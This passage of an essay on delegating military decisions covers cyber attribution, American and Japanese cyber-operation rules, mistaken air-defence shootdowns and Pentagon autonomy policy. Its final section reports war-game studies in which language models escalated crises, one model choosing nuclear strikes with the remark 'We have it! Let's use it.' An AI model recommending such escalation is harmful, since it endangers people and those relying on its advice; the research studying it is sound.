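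A program that applied Bayes' rule could easily have attributed the attack to North Korea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before anyone saw the fingerprint, the probability of guilt was 60 percent for Russia, 20 percent for North Korea and 20 percent for others, and that the fingerprint appears in 95 percent of North Korean attacks. If nobody else ever leaves it, the probability that North Korea was responsible rises to 100 percent. If Russia forges it in half of its attacks and others never leave it, that probability is only 39 percent, and Russia is still more likely to be responsible, at 61 percent. The result depends almost entirely on how often an adversary forges the fingerprint. Nobody could have estimated that, since Kaspersky knew of no earlier case in which investigators had used this kind of evidence to name an attacker.

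Kaspersky published its correction a month after the attack, and the charges followed 31 months after that.

### What the secretary of defense could do alone

In October 2012 President Barack Obama's administration issued PPD-20, a secret directive on cyber operations titled *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked it the following year. The directive sorts operations largely by what they do to other people's computers.

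The directive did not cover network defence, which takes place on one's own system or, with the owner's consent, on someone else's. A defensive cyber effects operation was one that changed or disabled something outside the government's networks to stop an imminent or ongoing threat. It counted as a "nonintrusive" countermeasure if it involved no unauthorised access and had the least possible effect. Any other operation that produced such effects was offensive, except spying, which had its own rules.

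The president had to approve any operation that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". These included deaths, serious damage to property or to the American economy, serious trouble in foreign relations, and significant retaliation against the United States.

The directive also gave the secretary of defense standing authority to take an Emergency Cyber Action when there was no time to ask the president. Other department heads could do the same if they already had suitable powers. The official had to determine that:

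- the action was necessary in self-defence, to prevent imminent loss of life or lasting national damage to essential government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions;
- network defence and law enforcement would be too weak or too slow;
- significant consequences were unlikely;
- the action would be nonlethal in purpose and effect;
- it would be no larger and last no longer than the threat required.

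He also had to consult other agencies if practicable, and report to the president as soon as feasible.

These conditions mostly concern the threat, not the attacker. A separate passage required "all reasonable efforts, under circumstances prevailing at the time" to identify the adversary and the owner and location of the targeted machines. It set no level of certainty, and an official who tried and failed to identify them could still act. The emergency power therefore resembled interception, except that it allowed action inside other people's networks. It did not cover retaliation, which Eisenhower's instructions had allowed, and it went to a cabinet member instead of a general in the field.

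The attacker's identity still mattered indirectly. The secretary could not act if significant retaliation was likely, and he could hardly judge that without some idea of whose machine he would be disabling. If the directive had existed in 1998 and the intrusions had threatened lives, he might have considered disabling Emirnet. That would have cut off ordinary customers in the Emirates and perhaps angered a friendly government during a military deployment, and the teenagers could have switched to another relay.

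Normally the United States also had to get consent from the country where the effects would occur. In self-defence it could act without consent and notify that country afterwards.

### NSPM-13 and the four named countries

In August 2018 Donald Trump rescinded PPD-20, which had been criticized for its many rounds of consultation, and replaced it with a classified memorandum known as NSPM-13. According to PubK's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, the memorandum allowed the Defense Department and U.S. Cyber Command to start cyber operations without White House approval.

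Grant Schneider, the government's chief information security officer, said the following year that the new process was much quicker and had produced "operational success". According to WorkScoop, he also said it gave more authority to the people who needed to make the decisions. Outsiders cannot check the success because the operations, like the memorandum, are secret.

NSPM-13 delegates authority for a different reason than the emergency power in PPD-20, which let a subordinate act alone when an attack was under way and the president could not decide in time. Under NSPM-13, Cyber Command can plan an offensive operation for months while the president is available to decide. This is still predelegation, but its purpose is to save the president's staff from reviewing each operation. The commander planning the operation has time to find out whose network he is entering, while the secretary acting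 in an emergency may not.

In the same month Trump signed the defence act for 2019, whose section 1642 names Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as adversaries. The Senate's version dealt only with Russia, and the conference report by the U.S. Congress (2018) explains that the negotiators who combined it with the House's bill added the other three. The negotiators also criticised the administration for its "passivity", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others*.

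The section applies when one of the four countries is conducting "an active, systematic and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks, including attempts to influence American elections. It permits "appropriate and proportional action" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks, as quoted by the military association AFCEA. The National Command Authority (the president and the secretary of defense) must first determine that the campaign exists and may then authorise Cyber Command to act.

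Congress thus named four possible attackers without presuming that any of them was guilty. Under Furtherance, the United States would have bombed China no matter who had attacked, but section 1642 authorizes action against a country such as China only after someone finds that it is running a campaign. Requiring a campaign also helps guard against blaming the wrong country, because a series of attacks gives investigators more clues to compare than a single attack does, and an attacker posing as someone else has to keep up the disguise each time.

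The list could still influence the finding. An official who wants to respond quickly has an easier route if the evidence points to one of the four countries than if it points to a criminal gang or another government. A similar list in 1998 would probably have included Iraq. Attackers can also read the act, so a government that isn't on the list would have reason to hide by imitating one that is. The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer imitated Lazarus even before Congress wrote the list.

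### The American rules in 2026

Joe Biden's administration reviewed NSPM-13, and Trump's second administration planned to review it again. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) cited four people familiar with the plans, which also included revisiting the directive on responding to major domestic cyber incidents. One source spoke of wanting to "take off the kid gloves" in agencies that already had legal authority to hack.

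The strategy appeared on 6 March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026), each of its six parts resembles earlier policy. In August, the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* still treated NSPM-13 as the model for approving military operations. NSPM-13 therefore probably remains the basic rule for Cyber Command, though the government may have revised it without telling anyone, since the memorandum is classified.

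On 12 August 2026, Trump created a programme in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It lets vetted American companies, under government control, break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, calling it a "major expansion" of the private sector's part in offensive operations, though "not exactly 'hack back'".

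The companies receive no standing authority. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing. These officials hold delegated authority, because they do not have to ask the president. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

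Unusually, the memorandum also requires officials to assume that a foreign group is neither part of a government nor wholly under a government's direction unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. The United States is therefore freer to act when it knows less about a group. Kennedy's declaration on Cuba made the opposite presumption, that a state was responsible.

This presumption has a practical basis. Criminals commit most online fraud, and if officials had to rule out state control before each operation, doubt could protect any gang in a hostile country. The limit on physical harm also makes a mistake less harmful. But the presumption is weakest for groups that work for both themselves and a government. George, the hacker in Lin's scenario, belonged to a Russian gang whose leader dined with an FSB officer. Such a gang would count as criminal because the government does not wholly direct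 it, even if the FSB had ordered this particular attack. An American company could then be fighting Russian intelligence without anyone having decided that it should.

The payment arrangements could make such mistakes more common. Companies may sign contracts with victims, collect threat information from them, and propose operations in response. This gives the companies, but not the two officials, a commercial reason to find targets. The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company forfeits if it breaks its contract. A company that finds it has hit an American person or computer by mistake must stop and report it at once. The officials had until 11 October 2026 to write the detailed procedures. A classified annex governs how they check that a target is criminal.

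### MonsterMind

All these rules leave a person to decide whether to act. In August 2014 Snowden told the journalist James Bamford, in an interview for *Wired*, that the NSA was developing a program that would act without a human decision. The program, called MonsterMind, would watch internet traffic entering the United States for patterns that indicated a foreign attack, then automatically block the attack and fire back.

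Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in uninvolved countries. Somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then strike a Russian hospital. He also thought the system would violate Americans' constitutional rights, because it could recognise attacks only by examining practically all private communications arriving from abroad.

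This account comes only from Snowden, who said the program was still in development. The NSA did not confirm it, and nobody has shown publicly that such a system ever attacked anything. The account is also hard to reconcile with PPD-20, which Snowden had leaked, because an Emergency Cyber Action required a department head to make several judgements about the particular case, and a program reacting within seconds could not have waited for them. However, the directive also told agencies to draft criteria for responding to "persistent malicious cyber activity", which the president would approve in advance. An automatic response could have been allowed under that provision if it used the minimum action and was unlikely to have significant consequences.

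Snowden's objection about innocent machines holds whether or not MonsterMind existed. It is a strong objection to automatic counterattack, because the program would hit the last computer in the chain, which the attacker chooses. It has little force against automatic blocking.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Feaver and Geers find three features of nuclear war that made leaders consider predelegation, and all three apply to computer networks. Attacks are fast, they come as a surprise, and only specialists understand the technology.

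Surprise may be the hardest to plan for. Eisenhower's drafters could list the kinds of attack that would allow commanders to strike back because a fleet could be bombed in only a limited number of ways. When Feaver and Geers wrote, antivirus companies were collecting more than 100,000 distinct samples of malicious code a day, and the best attacks exploit flaws that only the attacker knows about. Feaver and Geers conclude that instructions for cyber commanders may have to be looser than the nuclear ones were, and that authority may have to extend further down the chain of command. Eisenhower's instructions gave authority only to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces and those above them, whereas the first person to see a cyber intrusion may be a technician.

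Specialisation creates a different problem. A president can understand a proposal to bomb a factory without knowing any aerodynamics, but one who misunderstands how an intrusion works may choose the wrong response to it. Feaver and Geers suggest that leaders could therefore do better by calmly describing the outcomes they want beforehand than by choosing among technical options during an attack. This is a good argument for written instructions even if the president can always be reached.

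They note that a malicious command crosses the world almost instantly, but that an intruder usually needs many slower steps to get into position, and defenders can spot and interrupt each of them. A machine's fast reactions are therefore most valuable at the last stage of an attack, when defenders have missed everything earlier but can still block the final command without striking back.

Nuclear assumptions about attribution and impact do not apply to cyberattacks. For most of the Cold War, a ballistic missile had what Feaver and Geers call "a return address", whereas most cyber investigations end at a hacked computer that the attacker has abandoned. In 2008 malicious code turned up in American military networks, including classified ones. Officials suspected a foreign intelligence agency, perhaps Russian, but could not establish which. They still banned removable flash drives throughout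 the armed forces because the code had come in on one, a response that would have been right whoever was behind the attack.

A cyberattack is unlikely to kill the president or destroy the forces that would retaliate. Feaver and Geers expect leaders to remain available during a cyber crisis, so the main reason for nuclear predelegation does not apply. They also note that the damage is often temporary and that victims can sometimes reverse it quickly. This reduces the harm from a mistaken counterattack, but it also reduces the harm from waiting until someone has identified the attacker.

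Operators also know less about the effects of their own weapons. Military and civilian traffic run through the same cables, and a server that sends out malware may also support a hospital or part of another country's power grid. An officer can disable exactly the machine he intended without knowing what other services he has disrupted.

Feaver and Geers would let commanders move through a series of increasingly forceful responses, without waiting to learn who the attacker is:

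1. Discard the malicious traffic before it reaches its target.
2. Ask the police and network administrators of the country it comes from to stop it.
3. If they refuse or there is no time, enter the attacking computer and end only the malicious process.
4. If that is impossible, shut the whole computer down.
5. In extreme cases, destroy it physically.

Significant retaliation would still require a positive identification. Another suggestion is to tell the targeted computer's administrator and the local police what is happening and why, which would make a limited operation easier to distinguish from an attack.

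The first four steps follow sensibly from the distinction between interception and retaliation, but the fifth does not. A missile that destroys a server in another country is a use of force against that country, and its government will respond to the missile regardless of what the server was doing. The third and fourth steps carry the same risk to a lesser degree. Takedowns of criminal networks have usually been slower and more careful. When American authorities dismantled the Coreflood network of hijacked computers in 2011, they notified the owners of infected machines and needed their permission before removing anything.

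### Japan's law

Japan enacted something close to the third step. In its National Security Strategy of December 2022, it promised "active cyber defence", and parliament passed the legislation on 16 May 2025. One act covers the collection of communications data and cooperation between government and industry. A second amends the laws on the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to let both enter and disable a computer used in an attack, even if it is abroad.

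The police normally act first. Only officers whom the head of the National Police Agency has designated for their expertise may do so. If the computer they are acting against seems to be outside Japan, they must belong to the national agency, not a local force. They must have found traffic or a program that they know or suspect is being used for a cyberattack. They must also judge that leaving it alone could cause serious harm to people's lives, bodies or property, and that the need to act is urgent. They can then tell the computer's administrator to deal with it, or do so themselves, for example by deleting the malicious program.

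The prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to join the police response when an attack threatens important computers, such as those of the government or critical infrastructure, and the police need the military's special skills or information. The government must also find that the attack comes from somebody outside Japan and is unusually organised and planned. This is a partial attribution, because the government has to identify the kind of attacker, which in practice will often be a state, but does not have to decide which state.

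An independent commission must approve each operation beforehand. The prime minister appoints its chair and four members with parliament's consent. If there is no time to get approval, the officers may act first and notify the commission afterwards. The commission then reviews what they did and can recommend changes. The officers must also consult the foreign minister before acting against a computer abroad.

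PPD-20 offers the closest American comparison.

| | Emergency Cyber Action under PPD-20 | Disabling a foreign computer under Japan's law |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The secretary of defense or another department head | Designated national police officers; the prime minister for the military |
| What must be at stake | Imminent loss of life, or lasting damage of national importance | Serious harm to life, body or property; for the military, also a threat to important computers |
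| What they must know about the attacker | Reasonable efforts to identify it | Nothing for the police; that it is foreign and highly organised for the military |
| Outside approval | None in an emergency; other agencies consulted if practicable | Independent commission beforehand, or notice to it afterwards if there is no time |

Japan's law gives the power to more junior officials than PPD-20 did and allows its use against less serious threats, but it also involves an outside body, which PPD-20 did not. The law is also public, so foreign governments can read the conditions for using the power and see that they do not include punishment as a purpose.

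The powers began in stages. The government had until late November 2026 to bring the power to enter and disable computers into force. The deadline for large-scale collection of communications data, which would help officials find the attacking computers, is a year later. In the meantime, the police and the military have to rely more on what victims, companies and allies tell them.

### Aiming at the machine

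The police officer in this scheme answers a narrower question than India's cabinet did after Pahalgam. Like Tony, the administrator in Lin's scenario, he needs to know only which computer is taking part in the attack, and he can often learn that from logs and traffic records within hours. If Japan's police had faced Olympic Destroyer and found a server directing it, they could have disabled that server whether its operator was Russian, Chinese or North Korean, so the forged fingerprint would not have mattered.

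Japan's legal argument for operating abroad is similar. It treats these operations as police measures rather than uses of force, which its constitution restricts. If an operation might violate another country's sovereignty, the government can plead necessity, which does not depend on that country being at fault. Japan therefore does not have to accuse the country whose server it enters.

But the plea of necessity is narrower than the statute, which lets the police act to prevent serious harm to property. A gang's attempt to empty a mid-sized company's accounts might well meet the statute's test without posing the grave peril that necessity requires. The commission and the foreign minister could stop a police operation in such a case, and whether Japan complies with international law will depend largely on how strict they are. In urgent cases, however, the commission reviews the operation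 only after the server is down.

The Japanese Communist Party, which voted against the legislation, warned that entering computers in another country could violate that country's sovereignty and that the country might treat it as an attack. The government replied that the measures would be limited to removing the danger. That reasonably describes the intention, but the foreign government will see only that Japanese police or soldiers have broken into a computer on its territory. It may not know about the attack that prompted the break-in, or may not believe the explanation. Notifying the administrator and the local police, as Feaver and Geers advise, would help unless the local police are protecting the attacker.

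Critics also object to the surveillance the system needs. Article 21 of Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and the law tries to respect this by having computers select technical data, such as network addresses, without anyone reading the content of messages. It also excludes communications that begin and end within Japan. But a government that wants to find the attacking machine quickly has to watch a great deal of traffic unrelated to attacks, the same tension Snowden described in MonsterMind.

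Disabling one server also does little to discourage the next attack, because an intruder who loses a hijacked machine goes unpunished and can move to another, often within minutes. The law gives investigators time to identify the intruder, whom Japan can then punish separately through sanctions, prosecution or a public accusation.

Japan's 2025 law does not remove the danger of false flags altogether. An attacker may no longer gain much by planting false clues in the code, but can still choose a misleading server to attack from. Suppose a third party wants trouble between Japan and China, and attacks Japanese hospitals from a computer it has hijacked inside a Chinese military network. The Japanese police trace the attack to the right machine, obtain the commission's approval and disable the machine. They have accused nobody, but Chinese officers now have good evidence that Japan has broken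 into their network. The foreign minister might foresee this and object, but in an emergency he would have very little time, and the police might not yet know that the computer belonged to the Chinese military.

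## Air defences that fire in seconds: four mistaken shootdowns

A warship's crew has far less time to stop a missile than the hours Japan's police may have to trace the computer behind an attack. A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second might come over the horizon 25 kilometres away, leaving the crew about 80 seconds. The ship's last-resort gun can reach it only in the final five seconds. Armed forces have therefore let computers fire in air defence for more than 40 years, the longest operating record for this kind of standing authority.

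Air defences only intercept, so nobody has to work out who launched the missile, but a person or the system must still identify the object on the screen as a missile or a hostile aircraft. In 1988, 2003 and 2020, air defences misidentified and shot down two airliners and two friendly jets.

### What the computer does and what the operator does

| System | Weapon and reach | What the computer does | What automatic mode leaves to the operator |
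|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, on ships | A radar-guided gun, about 1.5 kilometres | Finds an object, checks from its speed and course whether it threatens the ship, tracks it and aims | Switching the mode on, and holding fire |
| Patriot, on land | Missiles, more than 100 kilometres against aircraft | Sorts objects by speed, height and path into classes such as aircraft and ballistic missile | Stopping a launch that the computer has begun |
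| Aegis, on cruisers and destroyers | Missiles, more than 100 kilometres | Tracks many objects at once and compares them with rules that the officers have entered | Writing the rules, and stopping a launch |

Patriot and Aegis crews usually order each shot at an aircraft themselves and reserve the automatic modes for use against missiles. Both systems use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An answer or its absence proves little, because transponders break and an enemy can stay silent or send a false code.

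In automatic mode, a system fires at whatever meets its criteria. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* shot at a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse a missile's radar. Some of the rounds hit the battleship *Missouri*, which had released the chaff.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes.

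The tapes show an airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. But early in the flight, a console operator briefly picked up a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the plane, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, with the weather carrying the signal unusually far. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14 and kept that label after one officer suggested that the plane might be commercial.

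In the last minute, a petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, though his own console showed it climbing. Captain Will Rogers's large screens could not show changes in altitude as they happened. His air warfare adviser could have checked the report by glancing at his own console, but he passed it on. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser said of his colleagues. Medical specialists who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an event reject information that does not fit. The crew had received intelligence warning of a possible attack that holiday weekend, whereas Petrov had not been expecting an attack when he doubted his computer in 1983.

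Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and had less than one minute to decide. He was also directing the gun battle, with one of his two guns jammed. He had permission to fire once the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but held fire because it was emitting no military radar signals. American ships radioed repeated warnings and got no reply. At about nine miles he decided he could not wait any longer.

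The rules of engagement allowed this. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the *Stark* had not fired back. Revised rules then allowed commanders to respond to hostile intent without waiting to be shot at. The crew first labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile". The revised rules reduced the risk of missing another attack but raised the risk of a false alarm, the trade-off Schelling described with his seagulls.

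Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. He also thought the F-14 label made little difference, since Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out that Crowe himself had told the public soon after the shootdown that the plane was diving and outside its corridor.

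If Crowe was right about the decision, a better display would not have saved the airliner. A program that read the height correctly would not have saved it either, if its rule was to fire at any unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship and did not respond to warnings. Many innocent aircraft could meet that description. Air routes covered at least half the Gulf, and airlines had scheduled ten civilian flights from Bandar Abbas that day. The last confirmed attack on a ship by Iran's air force was in February. The gun battle did make an air attack more likely than usual, but an aircraft's silence was weak evidence of one, because its pilot might not be listening to the distress frequency.

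According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch. They were not in the gunfight, which probably made the evidence easier to interpret.

### The Patriots, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the computers supplied the errors.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It appeared to the battery's crew to be heading towards them. They sent an IFF query, got no answer and had about a minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence at an object that met the computer's criteria for such a missile, and they fired, killing both of the Tornado's airmen.

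The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq might have. The crew had trained to recognise threats but not false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a neighbouring battery for information about what was in the air. The crew also lacked the codes for the military's main IFF mode, and the Tornado's transponder had probably failed.

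The next day a friendly Patriot radar mistakenly locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy air defence radar and fired a missile in self-defence, damaging the radar but injuring nobody.

On 2 April, near Karbala, a Patriot system displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The crew had left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby as a precaution, so it could not fire until someone ordered them to be made ready. When headquarters gave that order, the officer responsible did not think he was ordering a shot. The battery fired without any further command and killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot in an F/A-18.

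The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software. Psychologists call such excessive trust automation bias. The design suited a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation would be fatal. But Iraq launched few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot batteries.

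Suppose each sortie came within view of 25 batteries. That gives about a million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, so even a system that erred once in 500,000 would shoot down about two aircraft. A crew member who had watched the system work correctly for weeks would have good reason to trust it and almost no experience of the error he was there to catch.

The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war. The board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The Patriots also hit two friendly aircraft, so two of their eleven engagements, or 18 percent, hit the wrong target. As in the model of Baliga and colleagues, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when attacks are rare.

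### Flight PS752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for American retaliation, but left its airspace open to airliners. A few hours later Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv, almost an hour late. A short-range missile unit of the Revolutionary Guards shot it down and killed all 176 people on board.

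Iran's accident investigators found that the unit had moved during the night and that its crew had not realigned it properly, so its directions were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's main airport appeared on the screen as a target approaching the city from the southwest. The operator tried to report it, but the message never reached the command centre. He fired less than a minute after detecting the plane, and again about half a minute later when it kept flying. The Guards' aerospace commander said the operator had taken the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

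The rule did not allow the operator to fire when he could not reach the centre. Under Eisenhower's instructions, by contrast, a commander who lost contact with the president gained authority. Iran's rule was safer for a unit guarding a city with a working airport, but the equipment did not stop an operator from breaking it. The lost connection also removed the best chance of finding the misalignment, because headquarters could have compared the operator's report with its own picture of the airspace. Military controllers had cleared PS752 before it started its engines, so another part of the armed forces knew about the flight.

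Canadian government investigators agreed in 2021 that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat. They placed much of the blame on the senior officials who had kept the airspace open, and complained that Iran had not properly explained the unit's failures. In 2023, an Iranian military court sentenced the unit's commander to 13 years in prison.

Software that kept the launcher locked until approval arrived could have prevented this shootdown. But if the same misaligned unit had been authorised to fire automatically at anything that looked like a cruise missile, it might well have shot down the airliner without any operator disobeying orders.

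### What the defences have stopped

Reliable figures for interceptions are scarce, because the defender usually counts them and falling debris can look like a hit. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriots had succeeded against more than 70 percent of the Iraqi missiles they engaged over Saudi Arabia and more than 40 percent over Israel. Congress's auditors found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements. The 2003 figures are much better supported, because other sensors observed most of the interceptions.

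In January 2024 a Houthi missile got past the outer defences in the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot it down with its Phalanx gun about a mile from the ship. During Iran's attacks on Kuwait in 2026, defenders reportedly shot down 97 ballistic missiles and 283 drones. One drone got through on 1 March and killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, where no siren had sounded. Friendly fire destroyed three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during the same war.

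These numbers do not show how many of the interceptions needed an automatic mode. Such a mode is easiest to justify for a weapon like the *Gravely*'s gun, because a person who had to approve each shot would sometimes approve it too late.

### The exception in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has treated such defences as a special case since it issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before deployment.

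A weapon can skip this review if it meets all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises it and can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable;
- it selects materiel (equipment) as its targets, not people;
- it provides local defence against attacks that are very sudden or that come in overwhelming numbers;
- it protects an installation with people in it, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board.

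A related exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Under both exemptions, a weapon still needs testing and legal review. The system must still finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator. The exemption covers interception only, so a machine that traced a missile to its launcher and fired back would normally need the full review.

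The directive's categories don't fit the shootdowns of 1988, 2003 and 2020 well. Under its definitions, the *Vincennes* was using a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose the target and turned the firing key. Such weapons are exempt from the senior review. The directive does require displays that trained operators can readily understand, which might have helped Rogers's crew. But officials who focus on whether a machine selects the target could overlook the risk that a system will lead its operator to choose the wrong one.

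Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, but accepts that the department is serious about having rules for them.

### How far the limits help

Many people who would not let a machine choose targets in a city accept a Phalanx on a ship. It can hit only what comes within about 1.5 kilometres. The crew can switch it on when they expect missiles and off when a helicopter is due. It targets fast objects on a threatening course, and most such objects within its range are weapons. If it fires at a decoy or a bird, it does no further harm unless the rounds hit something else.

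These limits weaken as the weapon's range grows. The *Vincennes* hit the airliner eight nautical miles away, in a commercial air corridor. A Patriot battery covers a much larger area, in which friendly aircraft may greatly outnumber missiles. "Local defence" can therefore describe both a gun that protects one ship and a missile battery whose range includes a busy airway, though firing the battery requires much stronger evidence.

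The restriction to equipment also protects people less than it seems to. An enemy fighter counts as equipment even though it has a pilot inside, and the Tornado's crew died because a computer had classified their aircraft as a missile, which carries no crew.

Supervision has a similar weakness. An operator who sees a machine make a mistake can switch it off before it makes another, which helps if the first mistake only wasted ammunition but is too late if it shot down an airliner. To prevent the first mistake, the operator needs time and a source of information independent of the machine, such as a flight schedule, a visual sighting or a call to another unit. The Tornado's crew died partly because the battery had so little time and independent information.

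People made the fatal judgements in 1988 and 2020, so removing the automatic modes would not solve the problem. In December 2024 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook a returning American F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both airmen survived. A sensible policy would allow automatic fire only for close-in weapons and for objects too fast to be aircraft, and would turn it off where airliners fly and no attack is under way. That policy would not have saved White, because his aircraft appeared on the system as a ballistic missile. A battery should therefore also have to confirm such a track with a second radar whenever there is time.

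### The rule in 2026

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the latest version of the directive. On 5 June Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Unless the Pentagon has issued a new version, the 2023 exception is still the American rule.

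Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* said the update was still pending in late July and recommended that it tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse "operator-supervised" weapons with semi-autonomous ones. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed have proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law. A statute would be harder to relax than a directive, which the department can rewrite itself. The deputy secretary can also waive the directive's senior review in cases of urgent military need.

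The larger change may come from outside the directive. In April the military revised its doctrine for choosing targets, and it now envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that, according to the new doctrine, future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human always takes part in critical decisions. That is hard to reconcile with a Phalanx in automatic mode, unless the official did not count its older software as AI.

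Human monitoring is roughly what the directive already allows for interception. Attacks on targets abroad would lack the features that make it tolerable on a ship, because the weapon would go to the target instead of waiting for a threat to arrive, and a person would often have time to decide.

The Pentagon is also speeding up approval of defences against drones. In a memo signed on 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using these systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews of the weapons should take no more than ten days once officials have the information they need, and a system can get interim approval if tests suggest a low or manageable risk. The memo does not change the rules on when troops may fire. The deaths at Port Shuaiba are a good argument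 for haste, and shooting down a friendly drone does much less harm than shooting down an airliner. But a new system that mistakes airliners for drones would be most dangerous near an airport, where testers have the most civilian traffic to account for. Ten days gives reviewers very little time to check whether the testers have done so.

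## Language models as decision-makers in simulated crises

A Patriot battery's computer compares an object's speed and path with fixed criteria. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can read a plain-language description of a crisis and recommend what a government should do. In principle, it could handle events that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Since 2024, researchers have tested models in this role by having them play governments in invented crises.

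### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model play eight countries named after colours. On each of 14 simulated days, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions, which ranged from waiting or trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Each action earned points, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, with non-violent escalation earning 12. A country's escalation score was its total points for the day.

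"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" reports tests of five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack), with ten games for each combination. In the neutral scenario, the average escalation score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single day, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear strikes about 7 percent of the time, once explaining, "We have it! Let's use it." For GPT-3.5, nuclear strikes made up only 0.2 percent of actions in the neutral scenario, but with eight countries acting for two weeks, that came to more than one strike per game on average.

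In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave the same war game to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, which simulated whole teams in 80 games for each set-up. The players advised an American president while Chinese militia boats crowded an aircraft carrier's escort near Taiwan. They first recommended rules for opening fire, including whether to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to plan what to do next.

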